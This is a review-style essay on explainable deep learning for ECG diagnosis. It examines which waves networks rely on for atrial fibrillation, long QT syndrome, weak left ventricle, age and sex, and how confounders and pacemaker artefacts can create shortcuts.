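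Xu and colleagues left out first-degree AV block, which would have been the most useful category. Its main sign is a long PR interval, so a network that made little use of P waves should confuse it with a normal ECG.

Xu and colleagues also plotted the RR intervals of several rhythms. AF was easy to distinguish from normal rhythm, but it overlapped with sinus arrhythmia, in which the heart rate varies although each beat starts normally. A network that used only the rhythm would therefore misclassify some people with sinus arrhythmia. The average shape of a single beat did distinguish AF from sinus arrhythmia. The plots show that the ECG contains the necessary information, but not whether a trained network uses it.

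### Two networks with different windows

A research group at TU Dresden approached the question by limiting how much of the signal a network can combine. Goettling, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *xECGArch*, built two convolutional networks that detect AF from lead II. They differ in their receptive field, the stretch of signal that can affect one output of the last convolutional layer. Its length in voltages is

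*r* = 1 + Σₗ (*k*ₗ − 1) × *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₗ₋₁

where *k*ₗ is the width of the filters in layer *l* and *s* is the number of positions by which a layer's filters move at each step. Two layers with filters five voltages wide and steps of two, for example, have a receptive field of 1 + 4 + 8 = 13 voltages.

Goettling and colleagues chose widths and steps that gave the short-term network a receptive field of 0.6 seconds and the long-term network one of 10 seconds, which covers the whole recording. Both networks average the outputs of their last layer over the recording before classifying it. At heart rates up to 100 beats per minute, a 0.6-second window holds at most one full beat, so the short-term network cannot measure the interval between two R peaks.

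The data came from four public collections and contained 4,927 ECGs with AF and the same number without. Only 492 of the ECGs without AF showed a normal, fast or slow sinus rhythm and no other diagnosis. The rest had other abnormalities, which makes the task harder than distinguishing AF from healthy hearts. The test set contained 986 ECGs, 507 of them with AF.

| Network | Receptive field | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
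|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 0.6 s | 94.3% | 93.7% | 94.2% |
| Long-term | 10 s | 94.5% | 95.6% | 95.1% |
| Both combined | | 94.9% | 95.8% | 95.4% |

The short-term network did almost as well as the long-term one, so features that fit into 0.6 seconds are enough to detect most AF in these collections.

The restriction does not remove all information about rhythm. AF is often fast, and at 120 beats per minute the average RR interval is 0.5 seconds, so two R peaks often fit into one window. The network can also estimate how many beats the recording contains by averaging its outputs. Zannini, Hammer and colleagues (2026) later trained both networks to predict the standard deviation of the RR intervals in *Cross-domain transfer learning strategy enhances interpretability of deep learning model explanations*. The average error was 41.6 ms for the short-term network and 22.9 ms for the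 long-term one. It is hard to judge how much of the rhythm the short-term network recovered without knowing the error from always guessing the average.

Goettling and colleagues infer from the better combined score that the two networks use different information. The evidence is thin, because the combination classified only about three more test ECGs correctly than the long-term network alone. Averaging two networks that use the same features but make partly independent errors could also improve the score.

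The heat maps suggest a clearer division between the two networks. Goettling and colleagues used deep Taylor decomposition, which distributes a network's output back through its layers and scores only evidence for the predicted class. For the short-term network, it highlighted the P waves in ECGs without AF and the fibrillatory waves in ECGs with AF. For the long-term network, it highlighted the QRS complexes in both. When the rhythm was regular, the complexes had similar scores, except that a beat that broke the rhythm scored lower. In AF, the irregularly timed complexes scored highest.

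The researchers chose this method after comparing 13 methods in a perturbation test. They altered the highest-scoring voltages first and measured how quickly the network's loss rose. The results for the long-term network depended heavily on how they altered the voltages.

| Order of alteration | Voltages interpolated | Voltages set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 0.82 | 0.31 |
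| Gradient × input | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.09 | 0.30 |

When Goettling and colleagues set voltages to zero, deep Taylor decomposition did no better than a random order. They trust interpolation more because interpolating random voltages hardly affected the network until they had altered about 70% of them, whereas setting random voltages to zero disrupted it at once. This is a good reason to distrust the results from zeroing, but interpolation is also biased. It can erase a P wave but cannot insert one, so, as they point out, it is unlikely to turn an ECG with AF into one without AF.

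Gradient × input ranked the region just before the QRS complex, where a P wave would be, as the most important for the long-term network, and the complex itself second. Multiplying by the voltage tends to favour the tall R peaks, so it cannot explain this ranking. The long-term network may therefore use atrial activity as well as rhythm, and the evidence that it mainly uses the QRS complex depends on one type of map.

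### Fibrillatory waves between the beats

In *Morphology Features Self-Learned by Explainable Deep Learning for Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (2024), Hammer, Malberg and Schmidt examined whether the bright areas on the short-term network's maps coincide with fibrillatory waves. Averaging a map over many beats would blur these waves, so the researchers had to find them in each recording separately.

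They used the 477 test ECGs with AF that the network had classified correctly. They subtracted a template of the QRS complex and T wave from each ECG, kept only frequencies between 5 and 10 Hz, and searched the remaining signal for troughs. They skipped signals that repeated too regularly, because they assumed these contained P waves.

They found fibrillatory waves in 277 recordings (58.1%). The waves' average relevance was 13.5% higher than that of the whole signal. The difference was 28.3% for waves between the end of one T wave and the start of the next QRS complex, where no other wave overlaps them.

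About three fifths of this difference comes from the waves' location between the T wave and the next QRS complex. Relevance scores run up to 1 in each recording and average about 0.25 over the whole signal. The average for this region was 0.043 higher, and the average for fibrillatory waves within it was another 0.027 higher. The region as a whole may score higher because the detector missed faint waves there, or because the network responds to something else, such as noise. Hammer, Malberg and Schmidt think that their filter and the variety of recordings largely rule out noise, but they filtered only the signal in which they searched for waves. The network also received the frequencies outside the filter's band.

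The effect size is also probably too high because they tried several detector settings and kept those that gave the detected waves the highest relevance. This favours the hypothesis they were testing, and a fair estimate would require new recordings with the settings already fixed. The network still detected AF in the other 41.9% of recordings, where they found no fibrillatory waves, so it must have used fainter waves or other features there.

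Relevance was highest on the side of each fibrillatory wave facing the next QRS complex, even when the other side was steeper and so easier to detect. The researchers suggest that the network uses the distance to the next QRS complex to tell fibrillatory waves from P waves, which come at a fixed interval before the complex. If they are right, even a network that responds mainly to atrial activity needs the QRS complex as a reference point.

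### Pretraining a network to find R peaks

The long-term network gives QRS complexes high relevance scores, but it could be using either their timing or their shape. *Fusion of automatically learned rhythm and morphology features matches diagnostic criteria* (2025), another study of xECGArch, reports an accuracy of 96.3% on 1,521 ECGs and a strong correlation between the long-term network's relevance scores and the rhythm. This correlation is better evidence that the network uses timing than high QRS scores alone, because there would be no direct reason for the scores to follow timing if the network used only the shape of each complex.

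A beat's timing and its QRS shape are related. A premature beat from the ventricles comes early and has a wide QRS complex. In AF, when a short interval follows a long one, the beat that ends the short interval sometimes travels through the ventricles abnormally, which also widens the complex. A network that responded to unusual shapes could therefore give irregular beats different scores without measuring intervals.

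In *Transfer Learning to Focus Self-Learning AI on Rhythm Improves Interpretability*, Hammer, Zannini and colleagues (2025) tried to separate timing from shape through training. They first trained the long-term network to mark R peaks, which it did with an F1 score of 98.1%. They then froze the weights of the first layers and retrained the network to detect AF, so the first layers kept what they had learned for locating R peaks and only the later layers could adapt to AF. They tested the network on the same 986 ECGs as before.

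| Frozen layers (of 9) | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no pretraining | 94.9% | 95.6% | 95.1% |
| 0 | 91.3% | 95.2% | 93.3% |
| 3 | 92.1% | 94.4% | 93.3% |
| 4 | 91.7% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 5 | 90.3% | 92.7% | 91.6% |
| 6 | 90.9% | 89.8% | 90.7% |
| 7 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 90.6% |
| 8 | 93.7% | 78.7% | 87.6% |

As the number of frozen layers rose to seven, deep Taylor decomposition assigned more of the relevance to the R peaks and less to the P and T waves. The F1 score fell only moderately, but the errors shifted sharply toward false positives. With no frozen layers, the network missed 44 of the 507 ECGs with AF and wrongly flagged 23 of the 479 without it. With eight frozen layers, it missed 32 and wrongly flagged 102.

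A network that followed the rule "irregular means AF" would make errors of this kind. More than 90% of the test ECGs without AF had some other abnormality, so there were many opportunities for false alarms. On this reading, Hammer and colleagues' freezing of layers had prevented the network from learning the P waves or other features that distinguish AF from other irregular rhythms.

The network may also have had too few trainable layers, since freezing eight left only one convolutional layer and the final classifier to adapt. The heat maps partly support this explanation. Between seven and eight frozen layers, the relevance of the R peaks dropped and that of the T waves rose, which should not happen in a network that had come to rely purely on rhythm. A shift in the decision threshold could also exchange specificity for sensitivity, but it cannot explain the whole loss, because the average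 of the two fell from 93% to 86%.

Zannini and colleagues provide more direct evidence for the rhythm explanation. They pretrained the long-term network to predict the variability of the RR intervals instead of the position of the R peaks. With eight frozen layers, it wrongly flagged 18.2% of the ECGs without AF. These false alarms were concentrated among people with very irregular rhythms. The standard deviation of the RR intervals averaged 51% of their mean in the misclassified ECGs and 23% in those classified correctly. Hammer and colleagues used a different pretraining task, so the same explanation is likely but not certain for their network.

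They also tested whether variation in the RR intervals or in R-peak height, one aspect of QRS shape, predicted how certain the networks were about ECGs they classified correctly. For the long-term network with rhythm pretraining, RR variation was a significant predictor in all eight versions tested, while R-peak height was significant in only three, including the original. This favours timing over shape, although the analysis did not include the width or form of the QRS complex.

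The same study pretrained the short-term network to find P waves. Freezing more layers then moved relevance towards the P waves in ECGs without AF. With eight frozen layers, RR variation no longer predicted the network's certainty. Accuracy fell from 93.9% with no frozen layers to 85.7% at worst. Restricting a network to P waves therefore reduced its accuracy about as much as restricting it to rhythm. The best pairing of a rhythm network with a P-wave network reached 96.0%, compared with 95.3% for the original xECGArch. Zannini and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. They selected the best pairing on the test ECGs, so the improvement is probably somewhat inflated.

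The heat map for R peaks became cleaner as the network's rule became worse, although both transfer-learning studies present relevance concentrated on the expected waves as a gain in interpretability. If the network flags every irregular rhythm, it is using a shortcut, even though a map that highlights only the R peaks describes that rule accurately.

Freezing layers would also reduce performance more in screening than the F1 scores suggest, because half of the test ECGs showed AF. If a clinic screened 1,000 people, 20 of whom had AF, the network without frozen layers would raise about 65 alarms at its measured sensitivity and specificity, and about 18 of them (28%) would be correct. The network with eight frozen layers would raise about 227 alarms, and about 19 of them (8%) would be correct.

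### P waves that count against AF

*Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification* (Bender, Beinecke and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence against the idea that networks generally neglect P waves. The researchers examined a network that Ribeiro and colleagues had trained on more than two million Brazilian ECGs to recognise six abnormalities, including AF and left bundle branch block. They took 200 ECGs with AF, 200 with left bundle branch block and 200 normal ones from CPSC2018, the collection that Xu and colleagues used. They computed integrated gradients with a flat line as the baseline, then aligned the beats and averaged the scores.

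In ECGs with AF, the R peaks had the highest positive scores. In normal ECGs, the P waves had strongly negative scores, so a visible P wave lowered the network's score for AF. Bender and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the analysis on PTB-XL, a German collection recorded with different equipment.

The amplitude effect cannot explain these negative scores, since the P wave has a low amplitude. With a flat baseline, however, the method could not have shown that a missing P wave raises the score for AF. In individual AF recordings, the researchers mostly found bright R waves and only rarely a bright area where the P wave was missing. This resembles the map that Xu and colleagues published. If Bender and colleagues had examined only AF recordings, they could have concluded that their network ignored P waves too.

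The two networks may still differ because they were trained on different amounts of data. Xu and colleagues used a few thousand ECGs, and Ribeiro and colleagues used several hundred times as many. A larger collection contains more people with an irregular rhythm but no AF. A network that relies on rhythm makes large errors on these people during training, so including more of them should make it more likely to learn P waves. Neither study tested the effect of the amount of data, so this explanation is a guess.

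Bender and colleagues acknowledge that the scores cannot show whether the network used the shape of the R peaks or the distance between them. They assume that it measured the irregular intervals, because the QRS complex looks similar in AF and in normal rhythm. This is plausible, but QRS complexes with similar average shapes could still differ in small ways that a network could detect.

For left bundle branch block, the QRS complex was again the most relevant part of the beat, as it should be for this diagnosis, but the network also used the T wave. In normal ECGs, a T wave pointing in the same direction as the QRS complex counted strongly against the block. In patients with the block, the T wave usually points the other way, but this raised the network's score only slightly. The method could have given an inverted T wave a high score because, unlike a missing P wave, it has a voltage. The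 network therefore seems to have learned the normal T wave as a sign of health more than the inverted one as a sign of disease. Bender and colleagues also suspect that the network had not learned another criterion, the absence of Q waves in the leads that face the left ventricle.

### Detecting AF from a single beat

A network does not need an irregular rhythm to detect AF. The Utrecht networks of Arends and colleagues detected it from a median beat with an AUROC above 0.95. The short-term network from Dresden also supports this conclusion, with an F1 score of 94.2% using a window of 0.6 seconds.

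The Utrecht networks had only single beats to learn from, but a network that receives the whole recording could still rely on the rhythm and neglect the P waves. The median-beat result also does not show which feature replaced the rhythm. It could be the missing P wave, the heart rate, the QRS complex or the T wave. Many labels came from the same computer program that assembled the beats, so the networks may have partly learned to reproduce that program's criteria.

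Rhythm alone can also be almost sufficient to detect AF. Goettling and colleagues list a classifier by Andersen and colleagues that used only heart-rate variability and detected AF with a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of 96.2%. Its test recordings came from a small database with few patients, and a more varied population would include more irregular rhythms that are not AF.

If either sign alone identifies about 95% of cases, gradient starvation could keep a network from learning the other, and only cases where the two signs disagree would reveal this. The eight-layer experiments show how a network forced towards using rhythm performs in patients with an irregular rhythm but no AF. No study discussed here reports how an ordinary network performs in patients with AF and a regular rhythm.

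The evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that networks trained on labels generally ignore atrial activity. Visible P waves lowered the AF score in the network that Bender and colleagues examined, and Mishra and colleagues' network lost most of its sensitivity when they blanked the interval before each QRS complex. Networks may still use P waves and fibrillatory waves less than they should, which would be a weaker form of the shortcut. Testing this would require comparing a network's performance with the best achievable on the same recordings.

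The role of QRS shape in AF detection is the least certain, because none of these experiments varied the shape while keeping the rhythm and atrial waves constant. Patients with AF differ from other patients in more than their rhythm. In the Dresden data, they were 72 years old on average, and the others were 61. ECGs change with age, and Wagner and colleagues found that an age over 75 raised their networks' scores for several diseases. A network could therefore gain some accuracy by detecting an older heart, partly from its QRS complexes. Testing the network on patients with and without AF who are the same age would show how much of its performance depends on age differences.

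## Other diagnoses: unexpected QRS reliance and the case for unknown signs

Locating the QRS complexes helps a network detect atrial fibrillation, because they mark the rhythm. Networks for congenital long QT syndrome and for a weak left ventricle appear to rely mainly on the QRS complex too, but the reason is less obvious. The known signs of long QT syndrome are a long QT interval and an abnormal T wave, and a weak left ventricle has no single sign on the ECG. These networks may be using a shortcut or a sign that cardiologists have missed, but there are also more ordinary explanations.

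### Long QT syndrome and the start of the QRS complex

About one person in 2,000 inherits long QT syndrome. Types 1 and 2 come from mutations in potassium channels, which help the heart muscle recover after each beat. Type 3 comes from mutations in a sodium channel. Many carriers have a normal corrected QT interval (QTc) but are still at risk of dangerous rhythms, especially if they take drugs that prolong the QTc.

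In *A deep learning approach identifies new ECG features*, Aufiero, Bleijendaal and colleagues (2022) trained a separate convolutional network for each type, using genetic test results as labels. The training data came from 458 carriers in Amsterdam and 10,000 controls who had an ECG before non-cardiac surgery. The team then tested the networks for types 1 and 2 in Leuven.

| Type | Carriers in Amsterdam | Carriers with a long QTc | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC, Amsterdam | AUROC, Leuven |
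|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 172 | 51% | 84% | 96% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 214 | 39% | 90% | 95% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 72 | 43% | 87% | 92% | 0.89 | not tested |

The networks recognised many carriers whose QTc was normal. On a sample of the Leuven ECGs, they were as sensitive as a specialist in the syndrome and more specific. Their average AUROC was still 0.88 among people whose QTc fell in the range where carriers and controls overlap. They must therefore have used more than a QTc threshold, and the shape of the T wave would be the obvious candidate.

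Aufiero and colleagues used a form of Grad-CAM to make heat maps for 100 control ECGs that the networks had classified correctly and with confidence. They took the highest score within each wave and averaged these scores over the recordings. Unexpectedly, the QRS complex scored highest for all three types, and its first half scored higher than its second. The T wave was clearly relevant only for type 3. In lead I, the typical QRS complex was also 0.17 to 0.25 mV lower in carriers than in controls.

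Aufiero and colleagues suggest that the mutations may alter the first stage of ventricular activation. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the accepted account of types 1 and 2, in which only recovery is abnormal. They also suggest that the networks relied little on the T wave because its shape varies so much between people.

The heat maps are weak evidence for a new sign. They come from the first convolutional layer, because pooling made it hard to trace deeper layers back to the ECG. Filters in that layer respond to short stretches of voltage, so a tall, steep wave can produce a large response before the network has combined features into a diagnosis. Comparing the maps with those from an untrained network would have shown how much of the pattern comes from the wave itself.

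The word "onset" may also be too precise. The researchers defined the QRS complex as the interval from 40 ms before the R peak to 60 ms after it. If they split this interval in the middle, the first half included the R peak.

The QT interval begins at the onset of the QRS complex. In *QTcNet* (2025), a network that estimated the QTc directly had its highest attribution scores around the QRS onset, the R peak and the end of the T wave. A network for long QT syndrome could therefore highlight the QRS onset because it measures the QT interval. This does not fully explain the maps of Aufiero and colleagues, which should then also have consistently highlighted the end of the T wave, but their T-wave scores varied widely.

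The lower QRS complex in carriers is stronger evidence because it was measured without a heat map, but it does not show that the networks used this difference. Researchers could test that by lowering the QRS complexes in control ECGs by 0.2 mV and checking whether the networks' scores for long QT syndrome rise.

### Attention on the QRS complex in every group

Cardiologists measure how well the left ventricle pumps by its ejection fraction, the share of its blood expelled with each beat. In *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Ozek, Mohan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to detect an ejection fraction of 40% or less. A vision transformer cuts its input into patches, here 100 ms long, and calculates attention weights that determine how much each patch contributes to the next layer.

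The training set contained 10,142 patients from seven sites in three American health systems. On 4,092 patients from three other sites in the same systems, the network had an AUROC of 0.878, ranging from 0.836 to 0.917 across sites. Sensitivity was 81.2% and specificity 81.0%. Because just 8.7% of these patients had a weak ventricle, only 29% of the alarms were correct.

Ozek and colleagues averaged the attention weights separately for correct and incorrect predictions. They also averaged the heartbeats in lead II and counted the patients with a diagnostic code for AV block or left bundle branch block.

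| Ventricle and prediction | Patients | Main attention | Attention on ST segment and T wave | Average beat | Conduction code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, flagged | 290 | QRS complex | Some | Broad QRS, faint T wave | 27% |
| Not weak, flagged | 708 | QRS complex | Some | Broad QRS, faint T wave | 18% |
| Weak, missed | 67 | QRS complex | Little | Tall, narrow R wave, visible T wave | 7% |
| Not weak, not flagged | 3,027 | QRS complex | Little | Tall, narrow R wave, clear T wave | 6% |

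Attention centred on the QRS complex in all four groups, which Ozek and colleagues interpret as reliance on a stable signal from the ventricles. But a pattern that is the same for every outcome cannot explain why the outcomes differ. In a simplified transformer layer, the summary that reaches the classifier is

*s* = Σₜ *a*ₜ*v*ₜ

where *a*ₜ is the attention weight of patch *t* and *v*ₜ is the information the network has extracted from it. Suppose the QRS patches have a total weight of 0.6 in two patients, and *v* is +1 for a wide complex and −1 for a narrow one. The QRS complex then contributes +0.6 in one patient and −0.6 in the other. It pushes the predictions in opposite directions, yet the attention maps are identical because they show only *a*.

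A network has to use the QRS complex in healthy and sick patients alike, whether it measures the complex's width or uses some irrelevant property of it. The weights also come from the last of three layers, after the earlier layers have mixed information between patches, so a QRS patch may contain information about the T wave.

Whether or not the ventricle was weak, patients whom the network flagged had a broader average QRS complex than those it did not flag, and attention extended to their ST segment and T wave. This suggests that a broad complex and changes in the T wave raise the score, although the averages cannot show which had the greater effect.

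The diagnostic codes allow a rough check using conflict cases. Based on the table's counts and rounded percentages, sensitivity was about 94% in patients with a conduction code and 77% in the others. Specificity was about 59% with the code and 83% without it. The network therefore often flagged patients who had a conduction disorder but no weak ventricle, much as an earlier network did in patients with left bundle branch block.

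Some of this difference is justified. About 21% of patients with the code had a weak ventricle, compared with 7% of the others, so a good classifier with a single threshold should flag a larger share of them. If the network's average predicted risk for patients with a conduction disorder were much higher than the actual 21%, it would be relying on the disorder more than the data justify.

The QRS complex contains legitimate evidence of a weak ventricle. *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction* (Hughes, Somani and colleagues, 2024) compared a deep network with models based on standard ECG measurements. The models had to detect an ejection fraction below 35%, and the test set contained 11,518 patients at Stanford. The AUROC was 0.94 for the deep network, 0.92 for a random forest using 555 automatic measurements, and 0.86 for a logistic model using only five.

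| Measurement in the five-part model | AUROC alone |
|---|---|
| Height of the T wave in lead aVR | 0.77 |
| QRS duration in V3 | 0.75 |
| QTc | 0.75 |
| Deepest part of the QRS complex in V3 | 0.70 |
| Heart rate | 0.63 |

All five are plausibly linked to the disease. As the ventricle weakens, its activation and recovery become abnormal, and the heart often beats faster to maintain blood flow. It is therefore reasonable for a network to rely on the QRS complex here, but one that used nothing else would miss useful evidence in the T wave.

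### What networks use to estimate age and sex

There are no clinical criteria for determining a person's sex from an ECG, so nobody can check a network's method against a textbook. The network of Hicks and colleagues depended mainly on the QRS complex. Its accuracy of 89% hardly changed without the P wave and fell only to 80% without the T wave.

Hicks and colleagues' heat maps highlighted the downslope of the R wave, so they used other methods to test whether it mattered. QRS duration alone classified sex with 69% accuracy, and adding measurements of the downslope in a logistic model improved accuracy by only four percentage points. The downslope therefore accounts for only a small part of the network's advantage. They suggest that the network may also use other features, or use the slope in a way that a logistic model cannot represent.

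Attia, Lerman and Friedman (2021), in *Deep neural networks learn by using human-selected electrocardiogram features and novel features*, measured how much of two networks' output standard measurements could explain. One network estimated age and the other sex. For 50,000 ECGs, the researchers trained "student" models to predict each network's output from 245 measurements, such as the heights, areas and durations of the waves. They tested the students on another 50,000 and calculated

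*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *y* is the network's output, *ŷ* the student's prediction and *ȳ* the average output. An *R*² of 1 means that the measurements reproduce the output perfectly.

| Network | Linear student | Non-linear student |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Sex | 0.49 | 0.69 |

The measurements explain about 70% of the variation in the output if the student can combine them non-linearly. Attia and colleagues offer three explanations for the rest. The networks may use features that physicians have not defined, the standard measurements may be too imprecise, or the networks may have learned false associations from their training data. The experiment cannot distinguish between these, so the unexplained 30% is not a measure of new medical knowledge, since it also includes whatever the networks got wrong.

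Attia and colleagues also tried to recover individual measurements from the 640 values that each network computes before its final layers. They recovered the maximum height of the R wave with an *R*² of 0.82 from the age network and 0.86 from the sex network. The PR interval, the distance between the P wave and the QRS complex, was harder to recover, with an *R*² of 0.43 and 0.37. Both networks therefore represent R-wave height more clearly than the PR interval, as one would expect if tall waves are easier to learn.

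But information can be present in a network without affecting its prediction much. Attia and colleagues recovered heart rate from the age network with an *R*² of 0.84, although heart rate and age were practically uncorrelated in these patients. The network may use heart rate to interpret other intervals, or it may preserve heart rate without using it. Concept tests are better suited to distinguishing these possibilities because they also measure a feature's effect on the score.

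### Is a sign outside the textbook suspect?

Some researchers regard unfamiliar signals as the main reason to build these models. An ECG combines the electrical activity of millions of heart muscle cells, and *Application of artificial intelligence to the electrocardiogram* argues that a disturbance must be large before it visibly changes a named feature such as the ST segment. A network can combine many changes that are too small to see. The results for age and sex support this argument, since the ECG clearly contains this information even though cardiologists cannot read it.

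There is similar evidence for disease. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events* (2026) reviews 13 studies with about 5.9 million patients. In several, networks distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients even when physicians had read the ECG as normal. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* (2025) recommends searching for links between ECGs and disease without a prior hypothesis. Developers would miss any such discoveries if they rejected every feature not described in textbooks.

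High accuracy can be misleading because a network can find a real pattern that has little to do with the disease. Hughes, Theurer and colleagues (2025), in *A deep learning phenome wide association study of the electrocardiogram*, trained networks to detect 1,243 conditions at Stanford and, separately, at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. At Stanford, the AUROC was 0.86 for respiratory failure, 0.84 for sepsis and 0.84 for menstrual disorders. A network that recognised women of childbearing age could probably detect menstrual disorders quite well without finding any sign of the disorders themselves.

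Many of the other results also seem to share a common cause. Of the 37 non-cardiac conditions the networks detected best, 35 were detectable from the outputs for four diseases. For example, the output for respiratory failure identified sepsis as well as the output trained on sepsis did, with an AUROC of 0.84. The ECG may reflect severe illness in general, or the conditions may occur in the same patients. In either case, a high score for sepsis does not mean the network has found a sign of sepsis.

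Networks for heart disease have the same problem. *Specificity of Artificial Intelligence-enhanced Electrocardiography for Cardiovascular Diagnosis and Risk Prediction* compares five established models in 233,689 people. The models were developed for a weak left ventricle, two valve diseases, a thickened ventricle and general structural heart disease. Each model's score was associated with its intended condition, but equally or more strongly with many other heart diseases. Correlations between the models' patterns of association ranged from 0.65 to 0.99. The score from a control model for sex was not preferentially associated with heart disease.

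The false positives in Ozek and colleagues' study fit this finding. About three quarters of these patients had an ejection fraction above 50%, so few were borderline cases. Yet 55% had a diagnosis of heart failure, compared with 25% of the true negatives. The network may have detected real disease that its label did not include. Flagging these patients is useful if they then get a general heart examination, but misleading if a physician treats the score as a diagnosis of a weak ventricle.

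Researchers should therefore test an unfamiliar feature before accepting or rejecting it. Its value depends on whether it still predicts the disease when other explanations are held constant.

### Telling a new sign from a confounder

A confounder is a factor such as age that is related to both the ECG feature and the diagnosis. If *D* is the disease, *F* the feature and *C* the suspected confounder, a new sign should satisfy

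P(*D* | *F*, *C*) ≠ P(*D* | *C*)

The feature should still help identify the disease among people of the same age, sex and general health. It is not yet known whether low QRS complexes do this for long QT syndrome. Aufiero and colleagues had no data on body mass index, heart ultrasound or medical history for their controls, and obesity is one known cause of low QRS voltage.

Obesity alone is unlikely to explain the difference. A confounder that lowers the complex by *d* and is more common in one group by a share Δ*p* produces an average difference of roughly Δ*p* × *d*. If obesity were 20 percentage points more common among carriers, it would have to lower the complex by 0.85 mV, more than half the height of a typical R peak in lead V5, to produce even the smallest observed difference of 0.17 mV.

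Age and sex are more plausible confounders. In the data of Attia and colleagues, maximum R-wave height was more closely related to both age and sex than any other single measurement was. Aufiero and colleagues compared the QRS complexes of carriers and controls without adjusting for age or sex. They also required controls, but not carriers, to have ECGs that the recording machine had labelled normal. If the machine treated low QRS voltage as abnormal, this requirement would have removed some low-voltage complexes from the control group only.

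Researchers selected the Leuven patients by the same criteria as the Amsterdam patients, so the second test could have reproduced the same selection bias. *Artificial Intelligence in Sports Cardiology* (2026) describes a later multicentre study of long QT syndrome with 4,521 ECGs from 990 patients. Its model had an AUROC of 0.81 overall and 0.78 for carriers with a normal QTc. These lower figures may reflect a harder comparison group, but they still support the idea that the ECG contains evidence of the syndrome beyond a long QTc.

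A failure to replicate can also be hard to interpret. When Hughes, Somani and colleagues tested their models for a weak ventricle on the UK Biobank, a collection of mostly healthy volunteers, the deep network's AUROC fell to just over 0.7, while the five-measurement model reached 0.83. At Columbia University's hospital, the deep network scored 0.88 and the five-measurement model 0.80. The researchers suspect that differences in signal processing between ECG machines caused the poor result in the UK Biobank. A real sign can therefore fail to transfer if the network's measurement of it depends on the equipment.

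In *Explainable artificial intelligence identifies and localizes left ventricular scar in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*, Nezamabadi, Sivalokanathan and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce confounding during training. Among patients with this inherited thickening of the heart muscle, heavier hearts had more scar tissue and larger QRS complexes, so a model could predict scar from heart size alone. The researchers used linear regression to adjust each of 276 ECG measurements for heart mass, age and sex. The model had an F1 score of 0.92 at Johns Hopkins and 0.89 in 248 patients in San Francisco.

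For new patients, however, the model used the raw measurements. These still contain information about heart mass, so the San Francisco result does not show that the predictions are independent of it. Comparing patients with equally heavy hearts would test this more directly. Adjustment can also remove a real sign if the supposed confounder is part of the disease. For example, a weak ventricle can widen the QRS complex, so adjusting for QRS duration would remove some of the evidence of the weakness.

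Matching patients during training is another option. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography Predicts Left Ventricular Dysfunction and Future Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2022) compared several training strategies for estimating the ejection fraction. Matching by age and sex gave the best network, with an AUROC of 0.947, so removing these two clues does not necessarily reduce accuracy.

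A physiological explanation makes a new sign more credible, particularly if it predicts where the sign should appear. Nezamabadi and colleagues found that QRS features in lead aVR helped identify scar near the base of the left ventricle. This is plausible because aVR records activity from the base of the wall between the ventricles, and scar slows the electrical impulse. An explanation that researchers devise after seeing the result is weaker evidence, because they can find a plausible explanation for many patterns.

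Genetic data can provide a more independent check. *Deep learning prediction of left atrial structure and function from 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2026) tested whether a network's estimates reflected more than age, sex and body mass index. The estimates were associated with 12 regions of the genome, including one with a variant already linked to heart failure and atrial fibrillation. Differences between hospitals' ECG machines are very unlikely to have produced that association.

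Testing a network within patient subgroups shows how much of its performance comes from recognising a related disease. Ozek and colleagues' network had an AUROC of 0.878 overall, 0.830 among patients with atrial fibrillation and 0.788 among those with cardiomyopathy (disease of the heart muscle). It therefore did more than separate people with known heart disease from everyone else, although doing so probably raised its overall score.

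For long QT syndrome, the most useful comparison would be between carriers with a normal QTc and relatives without the family's mutation. Carriers are more like their relatives than like surgical patients in background and in their reasons for having an ECG, though researchers would still need to match the groups for age and sex. Aufiero and colleagues chose not to use people with negative genetic tests as controls because there would have been too few to train on. A much smaller number could serve as a test set. If the carriers had lower QRS complexes in that comparison, the difference would be much harder to attribute to a confounder.

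## Artefacts, devices and patient identity in ECG, EEG and pulse signals

A network can also predict a diagnosis from parts of a recording unrelated to the heart's normal waves. A pacemaker adds electrical pulses, recording machines differ in how they process the signal, and each patient's recordings resemble one another. These features become shortcuts when the way researchers collected the data links them to the diagnosis. Some are large, so the amplitude effect that favours the QRS complex can favour them too, while others are hardly visible on the tracing.

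### Atrial fibrillation under a pacemaker

A ventricular pacemaker can keep the pulse regular during atrial fibrillation (AF), so paced patients can show whether a network relies on an irregular rhythm to detect AF. In *Influence of Pacemaker Artifacts on Deep Neural Networks for ECG Classification*, Graf, Hempel and colleagues (2025) used such patients to test the Brazilian network of Ribeiro and colleagues, in which Bender and colleagues had found that P waves count against AF. They formed four groups of 541 ECGs from MIMIC-IV, a US hospital dataset: AF with and without a pacemaker, and controls of the same sex and similar age with and without one.

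| | No pacemaker | Pacemaker |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.850 | 0.770 |
| Sensitivity | 63.0% | 42.3% |
| Specificity | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| AF missed, of 541 | 200 | 312 |
| False alarms, of 541 | about 27 | about 23 |

If the network had treated pacing as a sign of AF, it would have produced more false alarms among the paced controls, but it produced slightly fewer. It could also have treated pacing as evidence against AF and lowered every paced patient's score by the same amount. That would have reduced sensitivity but left the AUROC within the paced group unchanged, because AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. The AUROC was lower, so the network was also worse at distinguishing paced patients with AF from paced patients without it.

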